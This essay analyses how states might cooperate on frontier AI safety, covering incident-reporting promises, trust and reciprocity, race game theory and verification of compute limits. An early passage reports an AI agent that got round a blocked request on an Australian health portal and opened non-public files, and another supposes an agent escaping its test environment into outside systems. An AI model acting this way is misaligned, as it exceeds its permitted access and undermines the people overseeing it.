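# What international cooperation on frontier AI safety rests on: shared values, shared identity or trust

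## What states would promise each other about frontier AI, and why one side must go first

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program that does one job, such as reading X-rays, a single frontier model can write software, answer questions about law or medicine and search the internet. A model is called an agent when a developer gives it tools and lets it carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

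Private companies build most frontier AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their Chinese competitors. Most other countries use models built elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, says that a handful of countries develop advanced systems and chips, but that access to many of the models is hard to contain within borders.

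An AI failure at a company in one country can also affect another country. In June 2026 OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked one agent's request for information, the agent got round the restriction and opened files that were not public, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September by emailing a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

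The damage seems to have been small. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. But Australia had not detected the intrusion itself, and learned about it some three months later because a foreign company chose to write.

There is also reason to expect countries and companies to take too little care. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares AI safety with clean air or disease control, which benefit everyone, including those who contributed nothing. A country or company that tests its models thoroughly pays for all the testing but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. A government that wants more safety than it can produce alone therefore needs other governments to help, and without a world authority to compel them, it has to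 rely mostly on their promises.

### The promises

States have made or discussed five main kinds of promise about frontier AI:

- to warn each other of serious incidents;
- to exchange methods for testing models;
- to keep humans in command of certain decisions, above all military ones;
- to limit or pause the development of more capable systems;
- to help a state that an AI system has harmed.

Washington and Beijing have already discussed warning, testing and human command. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, he said both presidents had agreed that no major military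 operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Promises of limits and mutual help are further from being put into practice, but both appear in proposals for new institutions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey of 47 proposals for international AI bodies. The functions suggested for these bodies include enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies.

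All five promises depend on facts that a company usually holds, not the state making the promise. This is less of a problem for promises about, say, a government's own missiles. A government that has promised to warn its partners can do so only after its own developers have warned it, and in the Medicare case the developer waited until September to report what it had known in August. Some of these promises are also much easier to check than others.

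### Why the two sides seldom perform at the same moment

If two governments could deliver what they promised at the same time, neither would need to rely on the other for long. An exchange of testing methods comes closest to this, because each side can bring a method to the same meeting. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also advances capabilities, so a state may hesitate to share a method that would make its rival's models more capable as well as safer.

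The other promises have to be kept over time. A duty to warn applies when something goes wrong, and two countries will hardly ever have a serious incident in the same week. A duty to help applies only after someone has been harmed, which may not happen for years, or ever. A promise to keep humans in command applies every day, but it is hardest to keep in a crisis, when speed matters most. Even when a pause starts on an agreed date, each side has to renew its restraint every day while it can only hope that the other is doing the same.

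Military alliances have long had this problem. The political scientist Rathbun (2011) studies how the United States came to support the League of Nations and the United Nations in *Before Hegemony*. Rathbun observes that security organisations deal with future events that leaders cannot know when they sign, and that happen "infrequently and almost never simultaneously". Members therefore trade promises of protection rather than protection itself. States that agree to warn each other of AI incidents would likewise be trading promises about unknown future events.

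Suppose states A and B have each promised to report serious incidents. A developer in A then finds that one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and entered outside computers. A must decide whether to tell B.

Telling is costly. The report admits a failure, it may show B how far A's models have advanced, and if it leaks before A has closed the gap, criminals can use it. B on the other hand gains a good deal, since it can look for the same behaviour in its own models before they do harm. Say that a report costs the sender 2 units and is worth 5 to the receiver. (The numbers are invented; only their order matters.) B's first serious incident will come in two years. Counting both occasions together, the results are these:

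| What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| A reports now and B reports in two years | 3 | 3 |
| A reports now and B stays silent in two years | −2 | 5 |
| Neither reports | 0 | 0 |

Both prefer two reports to none. But when B's turn comes, it has already used A's warning, which A cannot take back. B ends with 3 if it reports and 5 if it keeps quiet, so on these figures alone it does better by keeping quiet. A can see this today, so it has a reason not to report either. Both then end with 0, and each meets a danger that the other could have described to it.

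A and B cannot avoid the gap by exchanging at the same time. If A offers its report in return for a testing method, B cannot judge what the report is worth before reading it, and after reading it B no longer needs to give anything in return. A also cannot wait to swap reports until B has an incident of its own, because that might take two years, and by then A's warning would be too old to protect anyone. So whichever state happens to have the first incident must go first.

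The delay adds risks that the table leaves out. B may have a new government by then. Its incident may be far more embarrassing than A's was, making it harder for B to report honestly. And if B never reports anything, A may be unable to tell whether B broke its promise or had nothing to report.

### Trust, reciprocity and multilateralism

*Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* states in its abstract that the party that moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and must therefore trust the other.

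Rathbun defines trust as the belief that one will not be harmed when one's interests are in another's hands. Between cooperating states, it is the belief that the partner prefers joint cooperation to taking advantage. When one side must act first, it is the expectation that the partner will reciprocate later. A reports two years before B is due to, so A's interests are in B's hands for those two years, and A trusts B if it expects B to report in turn.

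The definition also excludes cases where two states want exactly the same outcome, as when they fight a common enemy, and each does its part whatever the other does. Rathbun would not call this trust, since the states are exchanging nothing. If B would publish every incident anyway because its own public demanded it, A could count on hearing about them without relying on B's promise.

Reciprocity is the practice of returning what one has received. Keohane explains in *Reciprocity in international relations* (*International Organization*, 1986) that it matters so much between states because they have no common government to enforce agreements. Scholars had used the word for different things, and Keohane distinguished two of its meanings.

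Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. In practice, each side returns a defined benefit soon after receiving one, so a failure to do so is easy to notice. If state A gives state B a test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models this month, and B owes A a comparable test next month, A will know within weeks whether B has reciprocated and will have given away at most one test for nothing.

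Under diffuse reciprocity, members of a group meet general obligations over a long time without balancing each act against another. What they give and receive has to match less exactly, the partner may be the group as a whole, and cooperation depends more on norms of obligation. A member does its share for the sake of "continuing satisfactory overall results for the group", a phrase of Keohane's quoted in *How to understand international society differently*. A reports its incident to B because members of the group report incidents, and A may later receive a warning in return from a third state, C.

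Keohane thought that neither specific nor diffuse reciprocity was a perfect formula for cooperation, and both have problems when states share incident reports. Specific reciprocity requires a state to return something of similar value soon, but nobody has a common measure for comparing the value of warnings about different models, and a state that has had no incident has no warning to return. Diffuse reciprocity allows for delay, and it can include a country such as Australia, which uses frontier models but may seldom have a developer's failure of its own to report. Its weakness is that a member can receive warnings for years before anyone is sure that it gives none.

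In *Multilateralism* (1992), Ruggie thought that multilateralism was distinguished by general rules that apply to all members, and not, as in everyday speech, by the cooperation of three or more states. His counterexample is the trade system of Nazi Germany, which covered far more than three states but had no general rule. Germany made a separate deal with each country, fixing the goods, quantities and prices. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, two countries could also bargain over a tariff in private, but they had to extend the lower rate to every other member.

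Ruggie defines multilateralism as coordination among three or more states according to general principles. These principles set out the right conduct for a class of actions, regardless of a member's particular interests or the circumstances of the case. Other scholars call this qualitative multilateralism. Ruggie's example from security is a system in which state A pledges to defend B against C and C against B. When A signs, it cannot know which of them it will have to help, whereas in an ordinary alliance it chooses its ally in advance.

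Applied to AI, the rule would require any member that has a serious incident to warn all the others, including those it dislikes, and members would accept this before knowing who will have the first incident. A channel between two governments may be useful, but it does not meet Ruggie's definition, and many larger gatherings have not fully met it either. Natorski applies the definition to multilateral documents on AI and finds general principles about how governments describe the technology: it opens a new era, it is inevitable, and it brings both opportunity and risk. None of these principles covers what one state owes another after an accident.

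Ruggie adds that successful multilateral arrangements seem to produce an expectation of diffuse reciprocity, in which benefits roughly even out over time, while bilateral ones rest on specific reciprocity, a direct exchange between the two sides. He calls the multilateral form highly demanding and expects it to be less common than the alternatives. Under such an arrangement, a government that reports an incident accepts the disadvantages of disclosure now without knowing who will reciprocate or when.

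### Four reasons to rely on a partner

Writers on international cooperation give four main answers to the question of why A might nevertheless report.

A may trust B to keep its promise because doing so is in B's interest, for instance because B wants A to keep sending warnings. This answer is the closest to Keohane's starting point that cooperation among sovereign states must be consistent with self-help. On this view, any two states can cooperate, whatever their form of government, as long as each has enough to gain from the other's continued good conduct. That could include the United States and China, but not two friendly democracies with nothing to gain from each other's reports. Any partnership would weaken as the gains fell.

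A may count on shared values, expecting B to keep its promise because both governments hold the same principles, such as accountable government and individual rights. This implies that democracies will cooperate with each other, while cooperation between a democracy and an autocracy will be limited or fail. Washington could then cooperate with Canberra in ways it could not with Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment paper allows for this when it suggests that some parts of AI governance may be feasible only in narrow coalitions, including those of countries that share values and objectives. Constructivists, the scholars who stress norms and ideas in world politics, go further. According to *How to understand international society differently*, they hold that diffuse reciprocity arises only among those who share norms and values.

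Shared identity differs from shared values, though the two often go together. On this account, B will keep its promise because both peoples see themselves as one community and count a loss to the other as partly their own. States with different institutions could therefore be expected to keep their promises to each other if their peoples shared that sense of community, but this reasoning would not apply to two democracies that do not see each other as kin.

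Lastly, A's leaders may trust B's sense of obligation, believing that B feels bound to keep its word even when breaking it would benefit B. They may trust others in general this way, or only a few partners. Because this trust is a belief that leaders hold, it is likely to vary more between leaders than between pairs of countries. Rathbun argues that leaders who think others are largely trustworthy will accept binding commitments when more suspicious leaders refuse them, and that they also prefer organisations with more members and fewer ways to opt out. On this view, a country facing the same partners and dangers could promise to report its incidents under one government and decline under the next.

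## When self-interest is enough and when trust is needed

Whether state A can count on state B's self-interest or has to trust B depends on what each side gets from keeping their agreement and from breaking it.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes this with four payoffs. Each state either cooperates or defects. It gets R if both cooperate, T if only it defects, P if both defect and S if only it cooperates. The table compares the earlier incident-report example with a second invented case, in which two states each either race for a more powerful AI system (defect) or hold back (cooperate).

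| What happens | A's payoff | Incident reports | A race both would rather avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | 3 | 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | T | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect | P | 0 | 2 |
| A cooperates, B defects | S | −2 | 0 |

The incident-report case is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −2 if the other defects. Yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

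The race in the last column is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Some writers call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma. Here A prefers to hold back if B holds back (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). Both outcomes in which the two states make the same choice are equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

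Self-interest is enough if A does better by cooperating even when B defects, like a state that would publish its incidents anyway.

### What the choice of game decides

If A were certain that B would cooperate, A would cooperate too in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would still get more by defecting. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma therefore have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties, or by dealing with each other so often that a government that cheats loses more in later cooperation than it gains now. Governments in a stag hunt already want to cooperate with a cooperative partner, but they lack confidence that their partner will cooperate.

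This is why people who disagree about an AI race often argue over whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Reassuring a rival may be most of what cooperation requires in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is wasted effort unless someone can also punish cheating.

In this notation, A trusts B in Rathbun's sense if it believes that B's R is larger than B's T.

### How much confidence a stag hunt requires

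Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will cooperate, and suppose that neither state sees the other's choice before making its own. If A cooperates, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If it defects, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P.

Putting the terms with p on one side and those with 1 − p on the other gives

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

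R − T is what A gains by cooperating with a partner that cooperates. P − S is what A loses by cooperating with one that defects. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of B cooperating at which A does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. In the invented race, R − T is 1 and P − S is 2, so the threshold is 2/3. A should hold back if it thinks B is at least twice as likely to hold back as not.

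The formula is the same however p is estimated. Each of the four reasons for relying on a partner can serve as a way to estimate p, and inspecting B's data centres would be another.

### Whether the dangers of a race lower the threshold

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt in which each state needs only a little confidence that the other will cooperate for cooperation to be its best choice. They borrow their assumptions from people who want the United States to build superintelligence first: the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They examine what follows from these assumptions without defending them.

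They find that a race to build a dominant AI system creates three dangers. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack or sabotage the leading project before it is finished. A system able to overpower the world's armies would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and rushing to build it makes losing control more likely. And the few people in command of such a system would have so much power at home that democratic checks might not restrain them.

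Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think a state would rather hold back if it believed its rival would. Their illustrative payoffs, matched to their description of the game, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above only 1/9. They say this critical probability falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, so "verification could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

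But the gap between R and P does not appear in the formula. What counts is R − T and P − S, and a more dangerous race can change these in several ways:

| Case | R | T | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A mutual race is worse | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Being left behind is worse too | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Racing alone is worse as well | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |

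The claim holds in the second row. A mutual race has become worse, so A risks less by holding back, and even odds that B will hold back are now enough. The gap between R and P is just as wide in the third row, but the threshold is back at 2/3 because being left behind has worsened as much as a mutual race has. This could easily happen, because if B races alone and loses control of its system, A suffers the consequences even though it held back.

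The last row supports Katzke and Futerman's claim. A state that races alone can also lose control, so if racing by any state endangers everyone, T falls along with P and S. Their claim is therefore strongest when the main danger is loss of control, and weakest when a state most fears coming second.

They also give an example in which the United States races. It is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers no better than losing control. So it races, because racing carries the smaller risk. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would hold back too.

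That is far from 1/9. The example does support the claim that danger lowers the threshold. If the chance of disaster from building the system were 50%, the United States would need to be only 50% sure of China. But the threshold falls far only when the danger is very large. Whether weak verification would be enough therefore depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

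They add that rational states that recognised each other as rational would see no reason to cheat. In their view, verification might therefore only have to establish some initial trust, which would grow as the states complied with the treaty. But rationality alone is not enough, because two rational states will both race if each expects the other to.

### The case for racing, and an argument that depends on being seen

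Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is in their usage AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon;
- whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else;
- a country's security depends on who that is;
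- a rival is racing or probably will.

They use these assumptions to draw up a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, then revise it twice. First they lower P to 1, because a mutual race raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war. Then they lower T to 3, because being first may not bring domination. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project.

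Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is right in the strict sense, because a state now does equally well either way if its rival holds back. But it does better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. With R equal to T, the threshold in the formula is 1, so a state would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. They do warn that only the order of their numbers matters, and that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make racing less attractive than it appears in the table.

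Their case is more persuasive when they argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and that no AGI race was yet under way in 2025, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries. Suppose A thinks that p, the probability that B holds back, is 0.7 if A holds back but only 0.3 if A races. On the revised payoffs, holding back is then worth 2.1 to A and racing 1.6. If p were 0.7 whatever A did, racing would be worth 2.4 and A would race.

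Even when the payoffs otherwise favour racing, a state can have good reason to hold back if its restraint influences its rival. For that to happen, the rival has to notice the restraint and believe it will last, so the state must find a way to be believed.

### Two models from 2026

The analysis so far has assumed the payoffs. Two papers from 2026 derive them from assumptions about risk and reward. They show when a race becomes a stag hunt, and when a stag hunt becomes a game in which each side holds back even without trusting the other.

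*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage over the loser. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but the winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

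States move from racing to restraint as C rises, where C is how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe victory is. Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. Under the paper's formulas, both race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses even if the other races if C is above about 8.9. Between these values the states are in a stag hunt, in which each wants to do what it expects the other to do.

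The same formulas give a trust threshold, though Roussel and colleagues do not calculate it. Each state would have to be about 79% sure that the other would pause before pausing itself at C = 2, but only about 20% sure at C = 5. Here greater danger does lower the threshold, as Katzke and Futerman claim. A disaster would harm everyone, so the prospects of a state that races alone worsen quickly as the danger grows.

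If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, mutual pausing becomes stable at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. When one state is ahead, the follower needs a higher C than the leader to pause, because racing is its best hope of overtaking. In the paper's model, if the lead is large enough, the leader sometimes pauses while the follower races.

The model makes pausing fairly attractive because a state that pauses can still win, and if two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of a completely safe victory. A treaty that stopped both sides from building superintelligence would give neither a chance of such a victory. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

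Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of C are rising, citing open letters, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. This is evidence that people are worried, but it does not show how a government would weigh the danger against the prize, and the model depends on that comparison.

In the second model, the players can revise their choice at every moment instead of choosing only once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government making them. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. Once the more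 advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Slowing from top speed to the pace of safety research gives up a share 1 − g of the possible progress. If both firms slow down, each forgoes (1 − g)(α − β) in profit, because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. If the rival keeps racing, the firm that slows down forgoes (1 − g)α.

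Fudenberg and Koh also use these two costs as cutoffs for the "effective hazard", a single rate of disaster that summarises how much firms stand to lose by racing. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms that start level with safety research cannot achieve lasting restraint. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing (their term for keeping to a safe speed) are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

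In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that expects its rival always to race will race too, because slowing down would earn it about 1.5% less. A different expectation about its rival would have led it to slow down.

The players are firms, which lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government that also counted lives lost would be more willing to slow down. But it might fear its rival's progress more than a firm does, which would mean a larger β. If the hazard is constant, a larger β lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged, which widens the range in which each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

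They also find that restraint between the two cutoffs is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

### When a state sees little danger, or cannot tell which game it is in

A government could accept both models and still decide to race. It might think its engineers will keep control. In Katzke and Futerman's example, lowering the risk of disaster from 10% to 1% would raise the required confidence in China from 90% to 99%. Or the government might value victory so highly that it would rather race alone than see both sides hold back. T is then larger than R, and no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile.

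There are serious arguments for both views. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that research on making AI systems act as intended may depend on having more capable systems to study, in which case slowing development would slow safety research too. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States fund a Manhattan Project-scale programme to build AGI first. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral pause would give China an enormous advantage, and cited Alibaba's announcement of a path to superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars.

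A single government that sees the danger as small can spoil cooperation. If A is in a stag hunt but suspects that B sees little danger, A has good reason to think B less likely to cooperate, and may race even though it would have preferred not to. Two governments that read the evidence about AI risk differently can therefore distrust each other without either doubting the other's honesty.

Cooperation can also fail when neither country knows which game they are playing. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study two countries that are unsure how much they would gain from a surprise attack. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if attacking has the advantage and a stag hunt if defending does. Each country has a private estimate of the gain, which may be slightly wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, both countries always defect in the only equilibrium, whatever their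 estimates.

A country whose estimate clearly points to a prisoner's dilemma defects. A country whose estimate only just points to a stag hunt has to consider that the other's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and that a lower one could make the other defect. If its trust threshold is above one half, this doubt is enough to make it defect as well. A country with a slightly better estimate then has the same reason to doubt the other, and the reasoning repeats for higher and higher estimates. Even countries that are certain they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other knows it too, therefore fail to cooperate. In many versions of the model, letting them talk beforehand does not help.

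Acharya and Ramsay regard these layers of belief as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions, not a literal account of how leaders think. The result also depends on the threshold, which must be above one half in the two simplest versions. A race with a threshold of 1/9 would avoid the problem, but one with a threshold of 9/10 would not. Superintelligence seems likely to produce this kind of doubt, since nobody can yet say how large an advantage it would give its first owner.

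### Agreeing on the terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to asking which of these simple games fits a given issue. There are nearly always many possible agreements, and states disagree about which is best, so they have to settle the terms before they can worry about cheating. Fearon therefore treats almost every attempt at cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem.

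In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and until one does, both are worse off than they would be under either deal. Once they agree, they play a prisoner's dilemma over and over, and if one is caught cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

Earlier theorists had stressed that cooperation is easier when states care about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other. Fearon agrees that this helps with enforcement, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. But it also makes bargaining harder, because better terms will bring benefits for many years, so states have reason to hold out longer for them.

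Suppose the better deal is worth 0.6 a year to a state and the worse one 0.4, and that each state loses 0.5 a year while there is no deal. If both discount the future by 10% a year and neither gives way at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of a little over a year. The delay rises to more than two years at a discount rate of 5% and to eleven years at 1%. Greater danger shortens it: if each state lost 2 a year from racing without a deal, instead of 0.5, the delay at a 10% discount rate would fall to about five months.

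The United States and China would have plenty to bargain over in a pause. A freeze at current levels would preserve the leader's advantage, while a higher ceiling for both would let the follower catch up first. Fearon also expects that states won't bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody can enforce. This may be a particular problem for limits on superintelligence, because the threat of ending cooperation later would do little to deter a state that expects to be dominant by then. But if the two governments believed a pause would hold for decades, each would have more reason to delay it to seek better terms.

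## What can be checked, and what follows when compliance cannot be

If state B breaks a promise about AI, state A's usual remedy is to stop keeping its own promises to B. This threat deters B only if both states expect to continue dealing with each other and A is likely to notice a breach. Verification is meant to make A more likely to notice, by collecting and assessing evidence that B is keeping the agreement.

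### How much detection a bargain needs

Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma once a year, with the payoffs R, T and P defined earlier. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, so if δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 now. If B cheats, A finds out by the end of the year with probability q. If A finds out, neither state ever cooperates again. Otherwise, A keeps cooperating.

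If both states always cooperate, B gets R every year, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If B cheats once, it gets T this year. From next year on it gets P every year with probability q, and R every year with probability 1 − q. Cheating once is therefore worth

T + δ(qP + (1 − q)R) / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) is no smaller than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

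δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R),

and solving for q gives

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P)).

B gains T − R once by cheating and loses R − P every year after A catches it. If cheating once brings B no net gain, neither does cheating year after year, because B faces the same choice each year until A catches it.

A common textbook choice is T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. If δ is 0.9, A needs to catch only about one breach in nine (q ≈ 0.11), because B gains 2 extra units once by cheating but loses 2 units every year after it is caught. If δ is 0.5, A must catch every breach (q = 1). Below 0.5, B will cheat even if it is certain that A will find out.

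The required q also depends on the time between occasions. If a state values each year at 0.9 of the year before and the occasions come two years apart, δ is 0.81 and the required q rises to 0.23. If they come more than about six and a half years apart, δ drops below 0.5 and the threat no longer works with these payoffs. This is a problem for a promise to help after an AI disaster, which might be called on only once in a generation.

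### Decisive leads and false alarms

The formula assumes there will be a next year in which to punish B. Suppose B would normally give next year a weight of 0.95, but sees a 10% chance that by then some country will have a lead so large that the agreement no longer matters. Its δ falls to 0.855, and A has to catch 17% of breaches instead of 5%. If B puts the chance at 50%, δ falls to 0.475, and even catching every breach would not deter B.

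If B expects to gain that lead by breaching, no value of q will deter it. A would have to detect the breach while it could still catch up or stop the project, so early detection is much more valuable than certain detection later.

States may also leave an agreement openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the environment, and found that they mainly set out how a member may withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. Unlike a secret breach, this notice gives the other members time to prepare.

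False alarms make cooperation harder to sustain. Let f be the probability that A wrongly concludes in a given year that an honest B has cheated, and suppose that this also ends cooperation for good. The condition becomes

q ≥ f + (T − R)(1 − δ(1 − f)) / (δ(R − P)).

| Weight on next year (δ) | q needed with no false alarms | q needed if f is 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
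| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | impossible |

B now has less reason to comply, because A may punish it anyway and the cooperation it would lose by cheating was likely to end by mistake eventually. Two states that never cheated would still have a 40% chance of losing their agreement within ten years.

Governments can reduce this damage by treating an alarm as a reason to inspect, or by suspending cooperation temporarily instead of ending it. But a milder penalty deters real cheating less, so A has to catch more of it.

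### What a partner can see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They can verify some promises much better than others.

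**Public releases and large data centres** are the easiest to check. Foreign governments can see when a company releases a model and can test it themselves. They may also want proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates such proof as feasible in the near term because cloud companies already have the secure hardware, although they do not yet offer it with their AI models.

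Large data centres have distinctive buildings and use a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI searched for them using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. It searched only for large sites and had no help from an intelligence service, so governments could probably find more.

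New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored site. They are less hopeful about chips that are already in hidden sites. As developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, smaller sites become a concern, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail.

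**Training runs** are harder to check, but research on how to check them is advancing quickly. A treaty would ideally ban dangerous development itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this intractable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly, and focuses instead on confirming that nobody is using chips for large training runs. A ban on large runs is easier to check, but it would also stop some harmless training and miss any danger that arises without a large run.

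Training an AI model leaves a pattern in a data centre's electricity use, which an outside party can measure without seeing the model. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes when the operator was not hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective concealment they tried, they detected at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

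*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, but from only one chip. The detector learned what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It found all 188 episodes of training concealed among permitted work, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method requires a complete and honest initial recording of the permitted work.

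These detection rates are far above the one in nine that a patient state requires in the textbook example. But they apply only to sites that inspectors already know about, and a government that meant to cheat would presumably use an unknown site. The chance of finding that site would then matter more than the quality of the sensor.

The false-alarm rates are also a bigger problem than they seem. If inspectors ran a day-long test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate every day at ten sites, they would almost certainly get at least one false alarm in a year. An agreement could not survive if each alarm ended it, so inspectors would need the right to enter a site and investigate.

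Limits on research are even harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers small experiments effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them with more computing power, which is easier to detect. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, some of them not yet ready for use. Several have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so.

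People may be a better source of evidence than hardware for now. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that had chosen its staff for loyalty. The checks they propose on chips still need substantial research before governments could rely on them against a state determined to cheat.

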